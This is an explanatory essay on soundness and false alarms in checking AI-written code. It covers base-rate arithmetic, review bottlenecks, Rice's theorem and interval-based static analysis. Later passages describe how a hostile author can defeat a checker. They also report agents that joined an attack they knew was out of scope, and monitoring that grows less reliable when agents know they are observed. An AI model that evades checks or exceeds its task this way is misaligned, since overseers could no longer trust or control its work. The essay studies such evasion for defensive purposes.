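# Soundness and False Alarms in Automated Checks on AI-Written Code

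## Automated checks, alarms and the arithmetic of error

Automated code checking uses one program to look for flaws in another. Programmers have relied on it for decades, and most commercial software goes through several such checks before anyone uses it. Much of the code now being checked comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code and run commands over many steps with little human input.

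An alarm is a checker's report that something may be wrong. A checker can err by missing a real flaw or by raising a false alarm, which reports a flaw that cannot occur in any run of the program. For most questions about what a program will do when it runs, no checker that always gives an answer can avoid both errors on every program. Anyone who builds or buys such a checker is therefore choosing some mix of missed flaws and false alarms.

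### One pull request and its checks

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their old invoices. The agent writes the feature and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that goes to review before anyone merges it. The code fetches the invoice whose number appears in the web address without checking that it belongs to the customer asking for it, so anyone can read a stranger's invoices by changing a digit.

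The first check is the compiler, which translates the code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the grammar of the language. A type checker, often part of the compiler, confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data, which rules out errors such as dividing a date by a name. The invoice feature passes both checks because fetching the wrong person's invoice breaks neither the grammar nor the type rules.

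The next check is a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it and reports possible flaws. Such tools typically implement a set of checking rules, according to *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024). Some rules only match patterns in the text of the code. Others track how data moves through it, or use symbolic execution, which works through the program with algebraic symbols in place of actual inputs. In the invoice feature, the analyzer raises an alarm because one rule matches a database query that contains text from the web address, which attackers often use to insert their own commands into the query. The alarm is false because an earlier line rejects anything except digits, which makes the attack impossible. No rule covers the missing ownership check, because nothing in the code states whose invoices a customer may see.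 The tool would need a specification to catch that flaw, meaning a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Here the agent also wrote the tests. They check that a customer who logs in and asks for her own invoice gets it, but they don't check what happens when she asks for someone else's.

Next, an AI reviewer, which is a language model, reads the change and comments on particular lines. It might catch the missing ownership check, or it might suggest better variable names. It does not work from a fixed list of rules, so nobody can state in advance which flaws it will always find. Such reviewers are now common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of 2,590 developers surveyed at a large multinational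 software company had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they review.

The last check is a human reviewer, chosen by the author or by software. She reads the changes, comments on lines, waits for revisions, and accepts or rejects the result. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), from the programming-tool company JetBrains, argues that AI authorship removes much of the information she used to rely on. With a colleague's code, she knows roughly how senior the author is and which parts the author tends to rush, and she can ask why a line looks odd. A language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. The study is small, based on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, but a developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues also complained that every pull request now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get.

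So the reviewer of the invoice feature has a false alarm, a set of passing tests and perhaps several hundred lines of code to read, and if she misses the flaw, it will ship with the feature.

### Four outcomes

Verifysoft's *Recall and Precision*, a tool vendor's guide, lists the four possible outcomes of any check on a code change under their usual statistical names.

| | Change has the flaw | Change is harmless |
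|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | correct alarm (true positive, TP) | false alarm (false positive, FP) |
| **No alarm** | missed flaw (false negative, FN) | correct pass (true negative, TN) |

Four measures come from counting the cells:

- Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker reports: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the checker flags: FP / (FP + TN).
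- The false alarm share is the share of alarms that are false: FP / (TP + FP), or one minus precision.

"Sound" and "complete" describe guarantees rather than measurements. A checker is sound for a stated kind of flaw if it never passes a program containing that flaw, and complete if it never raises a false alarm about it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that flags everything is sound and one that flags nothing is complete. Each guarantee covers only the stated kind of flaw, so an analyzer that is sound for division by zero can still pass a program that miscalculates invoices.

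GrammaTech, a vendor of static analyzers, equates soundness with 100% recall. That is correct if the 100% applies to every possible program. A tool that finds all 200 known flaws in a test collection has 100% recall on that collection but may still miss flaws in other programs.

Some authors swap the words "sound" and "complete". The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University calls a tool complete if it finds every violation of a guideline and sound if it raises no false alarms, which is the reverse of the usage here. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* warns about the same reversal. Published "false positive rates" are even more misleading, because industry reports often use that name for the false alarm share. The false positive rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of harmless items, while the false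 alarm share divides it by the number of alarms, so the results can be very different.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 changes, of which 1% have a serious flaw, and its checker has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The checker flags 90 of the 100 flawed changes and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of these 585 alarms, 90 are correct, so precision is about 15%. Someone could correctly report the checker's "false positive rate" as 5%, meaning the share of harmless changes it flags, or as about 85%, meaning the share of its alarms that are false.

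The cause is the base rate, the share of changes that are flawed to begin with. Harmless changes outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group is still a lot of changes. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same checker and the same 10,000 changes, precision moves across nearly the whole scale as the base rate varies:

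| Share of changes with a serious flaw | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The top row matters because researchers often test checkers on collections in which about half the samples are flawed. A checker with 95% precision on such a collection can have only 15% precision in real use, where flaws are rarer. If coding agents improve and serious flaws become rarer still, an unchanged checker's alarms become less likely to be correct.

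Better recall barely improves precision. If the checker found all 100 flaws in the original example, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%. Reaching 90% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or one false alarm per thousand harmless changes.

The checker is still useful. Before the check, a change had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw. That chance rises to about 1 in 6.5 after an alarm and falls to about 1 in 940 after a pass. If each alarm takes ten minutes to examine, finding one flaw takes a little over an hour of reading, which is little time for a serious security hole. But the person doing the reading finds that about five out of six alarms are false, and that may well affect how she handles the next one.

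### More code and slower review

These errors matter more in 2026 because people have less time to read each code change themselves.

The largest body of evidence comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard working paper that uses records from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' work. Firms took up coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that teams closed once the code was in use, showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Much of the extra code was held up at review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software*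 (2026), quoting Ars Technica on the paper, reports that the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

A revision of 14 November has data from 655 firms up to August 2026, and its figures are larger. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%. Part of that time is spent waiting in a queue, but active review also took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the increased volume by approving changes as a formality, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still has two reservations. Firms that pay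 for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern with other data in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Large gains in the amount of code written shrank by the release stage, which they attribute to human bottlenecks.

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so its picture of a review crisis needs some discounting. Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Most respondents (82%) said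 developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those same agents wrote.

Newman and colleagues had no such sponsor, though three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. In their survey, 56% of developers found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted authoring, and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than developers had wanted became more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Using AI to review was not associated with having an easier time, possibly because people with the longest queues are the ones who use it.

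There is good evidence that the amount of code and the work of reviewing it have grown, but not that agents make reviewers less careful. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents were introduced. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so agents are probably not the cause. Chen and Stratton found that reviews slowed down, and the two studies may differ because they sampled different kinds of project.

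### From undecidability to failed oversight

Put together, the logic of checkers and the shortage of reviewers suggest a pessimistic argument about using automated checks to oversee AI agents:

1. No perfect checker exists. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what that program does when it runs.
2. Sound checkers raise false alarms. A checker that always answers and never misses a flaw must flag some harmless programs.
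3. People ignore noisy checkers. After enough false alarms, developers stop acting on alarms, including the correct ones.
4. The same will happen with checks on AI agents. The people who oversee agents will learn to dismiss warnings, and oversight will fail.

Rice's theorem implies that no perfect checker exists, so a sound checker must raise false alarms on some programs, though possibly only on programs nobody would ever write. The theorem does not determine how many false alarms occur in practice. The 495 in the example above result from an ordinary 5% error rate and a rare flaw, and a checker for a decidable property could produce just as many if its builders had sacrificed accuracy for speed. Builders can also give up soundness, accepting some missed flaws in exchange for fewer false alarms. Showing that false alarms are common enough to put people off therefore requires measurements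 of real tools on real code.

Practitioners tend to treat it as settled that people ignore noisy checkers. SEI states flatly that "too many such false alarms rapidly lead users to ignore the results". How many are too many is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a false alarm. Some researchers count effective false positives, meaning every alarm after which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the alarm was correct.

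The last premise is a prediction by analogy and has the least support. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 1,202 developers answered a question about AI-generated review comments. Of these, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful comments, but 89% had checked whether comments were valid or relevant, and only 4% mostly ignored them. These are self-reports about comments on code, and developers may respond differently to a warning that an agent is about to do something dangerous.

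## What undecidability rules out, and what it leaves open

The pessimistic argument starts from Rice's theorem, which builds on the older proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Both results are precisely stated, and people who misuse them usually leave out a word such as "every" or "always".

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, and others run forever because a loop never meets its stopping condition. The halting problem is to write a program that, given the text of any program P and any input x, always answers whether P stops on x and is always right. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

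Running P is not enough to tell whether it stops. If P stops, the run will show it, but if P is still going after a year, it could stop the next day.

For any candidate halting checker, T, the proof constructs a program that T gets wrong. The program carries a copy of its own text, runs T on that copy, and then does the opposite of what T predicts. It loops forever if T predicts that it will stop, and it stops if T predicts that it will run forever. Barak's textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* turns this into a short routine called CantSolveMe, which accepts any halting checker and returns a program that the checker gets wrong. The chapter's example is a crude checker that predicts an endless run whenever the text contains "while" or "for". The routine returns a program that contains a loop but stops, so the checker's prediction is wrong. A cleverer checker would handle that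 program, but the routine would return a different one that it gets wrong.

### Behaviour and text

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about the function that a program computes, which maps each input to an output, or to nothing if the program never stops on that input. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

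*Universality and uncomputability* illustrates the distinction with two small programs that double a number. One multiplies the number by two, and the other starts from zero and repeatedly adds two. Both programs have the semantic property "the output is at least as large as the input." Only one has the property "the text contains a while loop," which a simple text search can check.

Static analyzers make use of this difference between a program's text and its behaviour. The rule that raised the false alarm on the invoice feature only matches the text of a database query, so it always gives an answer. Whether an attacker can exploit the query depends on the program's behaviour, and the text match is only a proxy for that.

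Some properties that depend on a program's text are also undecidable. One example is "this program stops on input 0 and has no variable named Yale." This is not a semantic property, because renaming a variable can change the answer. But anyone with a checker for it could find out whether a program stops on input 0 by renaming any variable called Yale and then running the checker.

### An auditor for deleted files

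Rice's theorem, in its strict form, covers a program's outputs, not actions such as deleting a file. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the closer result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program ever reaches a given state. It is also easy to prove directly that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program ever deletes a file.

Suppose a company sells a perfect auditor. It takes the text of any program, always answers, and answers "safe" exactly when the program never deletes the user's files. A customer who wants to know whether some program P stops on input x can write a new program, Q, with two steps:

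1. Run P on x inside a simulated computer, where anything P deletes is only on a pretend disk.
2. Delete the user's real files.

The customer gives the text of Q to the auditor and never runs it. If P stops on x, Q would reach its second step and delete the files, but if P runs forever, Q would never get there. So "unsafe" means that P stops, and "safe" means that it doesn't. The auditor would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the auditor cannot exist. Q runs P on a simulated computer because P might otherwise delete the files itself, and then the customer couldn't tell from the answer "unsafe" whether P stops.

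The proof of Rice's theorem follows the same plan, showing that a perfect checker for any non-trivial semantic property would solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that never stops on any input lacks the property. Because the property is non-trivial, some other program, G, has it. To decide whether a program P stops on input x, we build a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs G on the new program's input. If P stops on x, the new program computes the same function as G and has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never stops on any input and lacks the property. Checking the new program for the property would therefore settle whether P stops on x. If the program that never stops does have the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it and the answers reversed.

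### Checkers that always answer

Suppose a sound checker for file deletion always answers and raises false alarms on exactly 1,000 programs. Its builders could store the text of those programs in a list and have the checker pass any program on it. The checker would then be the perfect auditor, which cannot exist. The same argument applies to any finite number of false alarms, so a sound checker that always answers must flag infinitely many safe programs. Similarly, a complete checker that always answers must miss infinitely many unsafe ones.

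"Infinitely many" need not mean "often". Infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion, but an accountant hardly ever meets one.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato use a similar patch to show that no sound checker is the best one. Their checkers receive a program and a claim about it, and answer "true" or "don't know". If a sound checker answers "don't know" to a claim that is true of some program, a second checker can answer "true" in that one case and otherwise copy the first. The second checker is still sound, and it confirms everything the first one does plus the claim the first one missed. A sound checker can therefore be the best only if it never answers "don't know" to a true claim, and Rice's theorem rules that out for any non-trivial claim about behaviour.

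So a better analyzer is always possible. But someone has to establish by other means that each newly accepted program is safe, and adding programs one at a time will never cover all the safe ones. A useful improvement has to recognise a whole family of safe programs at once.

### Ways around the limit

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers, never misses a flaw and never raises a false alarm. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the obstacle but makes the checker less useful.

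**A checker can accept misses.** It could run Q for an hour and raise an alarm only if Q deletes something. Every alarm would be correct, but if P needs two hours to stop, the checker passes a program that deletes the user's files. Ordinary testing has this weakness, and so do analyzers designed to report only flaws their builders are fairly sure of.

**A checker can accept false alarms.** It could flag every program containing a command that might delete files, assuming that any command might run. It would flag Q whatever P does and never miss a deletion. It would also flag a harmless program that deletes only its own temporary files. Abstract interpretation, a method for computing over-approximations of what a program can do, yields far more precise sound checkers.

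A tool can answer "unknown" when it cannot tell whether a program stops. The International Competition on Software Verification, a contest between verification tools, gives this answer 0 points in its termination category. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program always stops. It earns 1 point for correctly reporting that a program can run forever, provided it also supplies a valid witness, which is a description of the endless run that other software can check. A tool loses 16 points for a wrong "runs forever" and 32 for a wrong "stops". Under this scoring, a tool should answer "stops" only when it is more than about 94% sure, because below that its expected score is negative.

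Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, scored language models on the competition's 2,328 C programs. In one version, they took ten answers from the same model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. This raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, from 225 to 2,895, although it left 23% of the programs without a verdict. With the same rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models, would have finished second and third among the competition's tools, with only 3% and 8% of programs undecided. This scoring clearly favours abstaining, but a software company would still have to decide what to do with the unknowns, since rejecting them all would block some safe programs and passing them all would let some flawed ones through.

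One way to avoid undecidability is to restrict the programming language. A program without loops (or other ways of repeating itself) always stops, so a language that lacks them has no halting problem, but it is of little use for most software. Type checkers impose a milder restriction. They typically reject a program that divides a date by a name, even if that line could never run, and programmers rewrite the line. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar restriction for AI systems. No program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs, but engineers could build models only from operations they have already proved to meet that standard, and could force every run to end.

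**Limiting the number of steps or the memory** makes such questions decidable. A checker can find out whether Q deletes anything in its first million steps by running it for that long, but the result doesn't cover later steps. A memory limit lets a checker cover the whole run. A program with a fixed amount of memory, and no outside input while it runs, can be in only finitely many states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so a checker can run it until it either stops or repeats a state. Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem for real computers is decidable in principle.

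Visiting every possible state is infeasible in practice, because one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 of them, or about 10^2466. Better methods avoid visiting each state, but they have limits too. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to a standard technique that checks a finite system against a rule about the order of events. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Großmann also notes that such results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to check.

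A checker can require a program's author to supply a proof that the program is safe, because checking an answer can be possible even when finding it is not. Cousot and colleagues give the example of the claim that a program P stops on input 0 within n steps. A checker can test this for any given n by running P for n steps, but no program can find the right n for every P, or report that none exists, because that would solve the halting problem. The checker's task becomes easy if P's author has to supply n, or, for safety, a machine-checked proof. The author then has to do the work of finding the proof, and the checker rejects safe programs that arrive without one. That work can be considerable even for an author who knows the right answer. In the study by Sultan and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid witness for only 41% of the programs that it correctly reported as able to run forever.

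**A monitor can enforce the rule while the program runs.** It watches Q and blocks the deletion if Q attempts it, so nobody needs to know in advance whether P will stop. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors of this kind, which work from the steps a program has taken, without predicting its future steps or examining other ways the run could have gone. They suit rules that a program breaks at an identifiable moment, such as a ban on deleting certain files. They cannot enforce "every customer eventually gets a reply", because a reply could still come, however long the customer has waited.

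The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block a deletion but cannot stop a deadline from passing. The monitor must also be able to work out whether the next step breaks the rule. Schneider's original account overlooked some of the consequences of this requirement, and *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrects it. A rule such as "never start a program that would delete the user's files" runs into undecidability again, since the monitor would have to audit that other program first. "Never do anything harmful" has the same problem. Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no program can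 always decide at run time whether an action will cause harm.

Even with a suitable rule, a monitor that stops a program halfway may leave a customer charged for an order that nobody has recorded. Many coding agents instead show a permission prompt before a risky command, so that a person decides whether to run it.

### Does undecidability defeat the auditing of AI?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that these ways around undecidability don't work for auditing advanced AI. It treats an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code. Its central claim is that no algorithm can certify the safety of such systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time.

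If the system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for deciding whether it is safe. If the auditor considers only finite hardware, the relevant result is Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines. If a system can modify itself, then under fairly general conditions no algorithm can tell in advance whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under rewriting.

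Most of this follows from well-established theorems, but it rules out only a universal certificate, which an auditor rarely needs. The reviewer of the invoice feature, for example, has to judge one program on one company's computers. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that certifying a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may take far too long, and that whether any particular system falls into the gap left by the theorems is an empirical question.

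The limited evidence suggests that ordinary programs are much easier to check than the worst case. Termination is the original undecidable problem, yet GPT-5 scored about 0.98 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure (F1) for recognising competition programs that always stop. Those programs are a curated collection, and Sultan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as programs got longer, so the result may not carry over to a large codebase. Still, Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that does well on the code that agents write for online shops.

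The point about self-modification is stronger, because a certificate for one version of a system doesn't cover later versions. Software teams already handle this by checking each change before they merge it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses the equivalent for AI, in which the system halts after every modification until it passes a new check, and objects that this makes the system slower and less available. For a pull request, this means a longer wait. Halting would be much harder to accept for a system that rewrites itself while in use.

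A second weakness in the paper's argument is that Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that rejects whatever it cannot verify. The paper dismisses this option briefly. It defines a checker as faithful if it passes every system that behaved correctly on all the inputs examined, and dismisses other checkers because they either pass nothing or reject a safe system. But rejecting a safe system is only a false alarm, which takes somebody's time but leaves the user's files intact. Correct behaviour on the examined inputs also does not show that the rejected system was safe. A company can require a proof before merging any code without contradicting any theorem. Whether that rule is practical depends on how much harmless code it rejects.

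Melo and colleagues propose a rule of this sort. The most useful part of their proposal is that if engineers can prove certain operations safe in any combination, the proof covers every system built from them, and nobody has to examine the possible machines one by one. Gumbau Mezquita misses this when he replies that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt still leaves no way to certify all of them. Whether safety survives combination is a harder question. Großmann argues that alignment generally doesn't, because individually aligned AI systems can form a harmful collective. Code has the same problem on a small scale. Reading a customer's record and sending an email may both be harmless, but a program that does one after the other can leak private data.

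Rice's theorem also applies to AI checkers. An AI reviewer is a program, so if it always answers, it is wrong about infinitely many programs. Gumbau Mezquita argues from this to a regress in which an adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, which then needs its own supervisor. The regress assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself, but a company can freeze the version of its reviewer. It also assumes that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it audits. Yet Gumbau Mezquita grants that when systems must supply a proof before acting, the verifier stays fast and tractable, so a small program can check the work of a much more capable author. Programmers have worked under Rice's theorem for over seventy years, and because the limit is the same for all code, it gives no reason to think that an agent's code is harder to audit than a person's.

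An author who knows the checker and wants to hide a flaw can aim for the cases it misses, so the rarity of those cases among ordinary programs is reassuring only if nobody is looking for them.

Suppose an author has a copy of a checker that always gives a verdict on whether a program deletes files. The author writes a program, D, that runs the checker on D's own text, deletes the user's files if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise does nothing. If the checker passes D, it has missed a real flaw. If it flags D, then D is harmless and the alarm is false. Users of an unsound checker can therefore lose their files to this trick, while users of a sound one lose only a few minutes to a false alarm. Soundness is worth many more false alarms against a hostile author than against honest mistakes.

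Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about testing. If a system's designer knows which inputs a faithful checker will examine at each stage, the designer can build a system that behaves perfectly on those inputs and misbehaves on all others, and the checker will always pass it. This is a strong reason not to rely on tests that the agent can see, let alone tests that it wrote itself. Choosing the inputs at random after the agent has submitted its code would defeat this construction, though a flaw triggered by only one secret input would probably still get through.

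The paper wrongly extends this result to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that such a checker can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. That is true of testing but not of reading code. An analyzer that reads "return 2 × k" can establish, without running the program, that the output is even for every whole number k.

It is uncertain how often agents will behave like hostile authors. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task and joined in anyway. Großmann also cites Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is observing them. These findings make it unwise to assume that every agent's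 errors are accidental, although neither involves an agent planting a flaw that a particular analyzer would miss.

Even with a sound checker, a hostile author can look for a flaw that no specification covers, such as the missing ownership check in the invoice feature.

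## Sound analyzers and why they raise false alarms

The best-known way to build a sound analyzer is abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Such an analyzer tracks descriptions of a program's values, such as "between 0 and 10", rather than the values themselves, so one analysis can cover every possible input. But the descriptions usually include values that the program can never produce, and the analyzer raises a false alarm when one of those values would cause an error.

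### Calculating with ranges

A concrete state is the value of every variable at one moment in a run. Since no analyzer can always determine exactly which states a program will reach, an abstract interpreter computes an over-approximation, which includes every state a real run can reach and possibly some that no run can. It attaches an abstract value, which stands for a set of concrete states, to each point in the program. The simplest kind records an interval for each variable, so "x is in [0, 10]" stands for every state in which x lies between 0 and 10.

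The analyzer also needs an abstract version of each operation in the programming language. Miné, in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, gives the condition that it must meet. Let γ(X) be the set of concrete states that the abstract value X stands for, F the real operation, and F♯ its abstract version. Then:

F(γ(X)) ⊆ γ(F♯(X))

In other words, applying the real operation to any state that X covers must give a state that the abstract result also covers. The abstract result may include states that never occur. If every operation meets the condition, the analysis as a whole covers every real run.

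For intervals, addition and subtraction work like this:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The lowest possible difference comes from taking the largest second number away from the smallest first one. Now consider a program in which x is a whole number from 0 to 10:

```
y = x - x + 1
z = 100 / y
```

The analyzer computes x − x as [0, 10] − [0, 10], which is [−10, 10]. Adding 1 gives [−9, 11] for y. That interval contains 0, so the analyzer warns of a division by zero, although y is always 1. The subtraction rule treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it allows for an impossible run in which the first x is 0 and the second is 1.

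This alarm comes from a shortcut in the analyzer, not from undecidability. The analyzer keeps just two numbers per variable, which makes it fast enough for programs with thousands of variables. This program has no loop and x has only 11 possible values, so a checker could test every case by running the program 11 times. Rice's theorem makes some false alarms unavoidable, but many that developers see come from shortcuts like this one, and an analysis that uses more computation would remove them.

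### Branches and loops

At an "if", the analyzer follows both branches and uses the condition to narrow the ranges in each. Where the branches meet again, it joins the two results into the smallest interval that covers both. Suppose a program sets a variable to −1 in one branch and to 1 in the other, then divides by it. The analysis of each branch is exact, but the join is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so the analyzer raises a false alarm about division by zero.

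One remedy is to postpone the join and analyze the rest of the code separately for each branch. This takes a lot of computation, because twenty such branches in a row can produce more than a million combinations. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, used this method only in a few functions that the analyzer's users selected.

Loops are harder, because the analyzer needs a description that stays true however many times the loop repeats. It starts with the state before the loop, works through the loop body, joins the result to what it had, and repeats until nothing changes. Take a simple counter:

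```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

At the top of the loop, the analyzer computes the counter's range as [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and stops at [0, 100] after a hundred rounds. A counter that ran to a billion would take a billion rounds, and the analysis of a counter with no limit would never end.

Widening forces the analysis to end by replacing any bound that is still moving from one round to the next with infinity. Here the upper bound has moved from 0 to 1, so the analyzer tries the range [0, ∞) and checks whether it holds. Inside the loop, the condition i < 100 cuts the range to [0, 99]. Adding 1 gives [1, 100], and joining that with the starting value gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) holds on every pass, and the analyzer found it in only a few rounds.

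The guess is correct but loose. After the loop, the analyzer can derive only that i is at least 100. If the next line reads item i of a table whose items run from 0 to 100, the analyzer raises a false alarm. A further step called narrowing replaces the guess with the tighter range [0, 100] from the check. The analyzer then derives that i is exactly 100 when the loop ends, and the alarm disappears.

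Narrowing doesn't always help. If a program starts with x at 0 and repeats x = 0.5x + 10 forever, x takes the values 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, never exceeding 20. Widening gives [0, ∞), and another round leaves the upper bound at infinity, since half of infinity plus ten is still infinity. The analyzer then warns that x may become too large to store. To address this, Blanchet and colleagues raised the bound through a list of thresholds, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, before letting it reach infinity. Here the bound stops at 100, because 0.5 × 100 + 10 is only 60. For a line of the form x = ax + b, where a is at least 0 and less than 1, any threshold works if it is at least as large as both |b| / (1 − a) and the size of the starting value.

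### Tracking relations between variables

The alarm about x − x + 1 disappears if the analyzer simplifies the expression before evaluating it. Blanchet and colleagues give the example of x − 0.2x with x in [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic yields [−0.2, 1], while simplifying to 0.8x yields the exact answer, [0, 0.8]. This is cheap, but on its own it only works when both occurrences of x are in the same expression. Few people would write x − x anyway. The problem is more likely to appear in this form:

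```
z = x
y = x - z + 1
```

Cousot, Cousot and colleagues note in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that this kind of pattern occurs in machine-generated code. Intervals alone again give [−9, 11] for y because they do not record that z is a copy of x.

A relational analysis does record the relation between x and z. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* describes one that stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where c is a constant. (An abstract domain is a family of abstract values and the operations on them.) After the first line, the analyzer stores x − z ≤ 0 and z − x ≤ 0, so x − z must be 0. This means y is 1 and the division is safe.

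Analyzing human-written code can require such relations too. One of Miné's examples computes an absolute value by copying x into y and then setting y to −x if y is zero or less. If x lies in [−10, 20], y ends up in [0, 20]. Interval analysis gives [−20, 20], because it doesn't use the test on y to narrow the range of x. If the program then took the square root of y, an analyzer that uses only intervals would raise a false alarm.

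Tracking relations between variables takes a lot of memory and time. Intervals need only two numbers per variable. With octagons, memory grows with the square of the number of variables and time with the cube, so a single operation on all the variables in a 10,000-variable program would take on the order of a trillion steps. Polyhedra, an older domain, allow linear inequalities among any number of variables, and the time and memory they need can grow exponentially.

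Blanchet and colleagues avoided this problem by relating variables only within small groups. On their largest program, the analyzer created 2,600 octagons with four variables each on average. Only 400 of these improved the result, and using just those in later runs cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes.

### Astrée at Airbus

That program was the first large test of Astrée, an analyzer that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in November 2001. Astrée looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as divisions by zero, accesses outside an array and numbers too large to store. The rules of C already define most of these errors, so nobody has to write a specification first.

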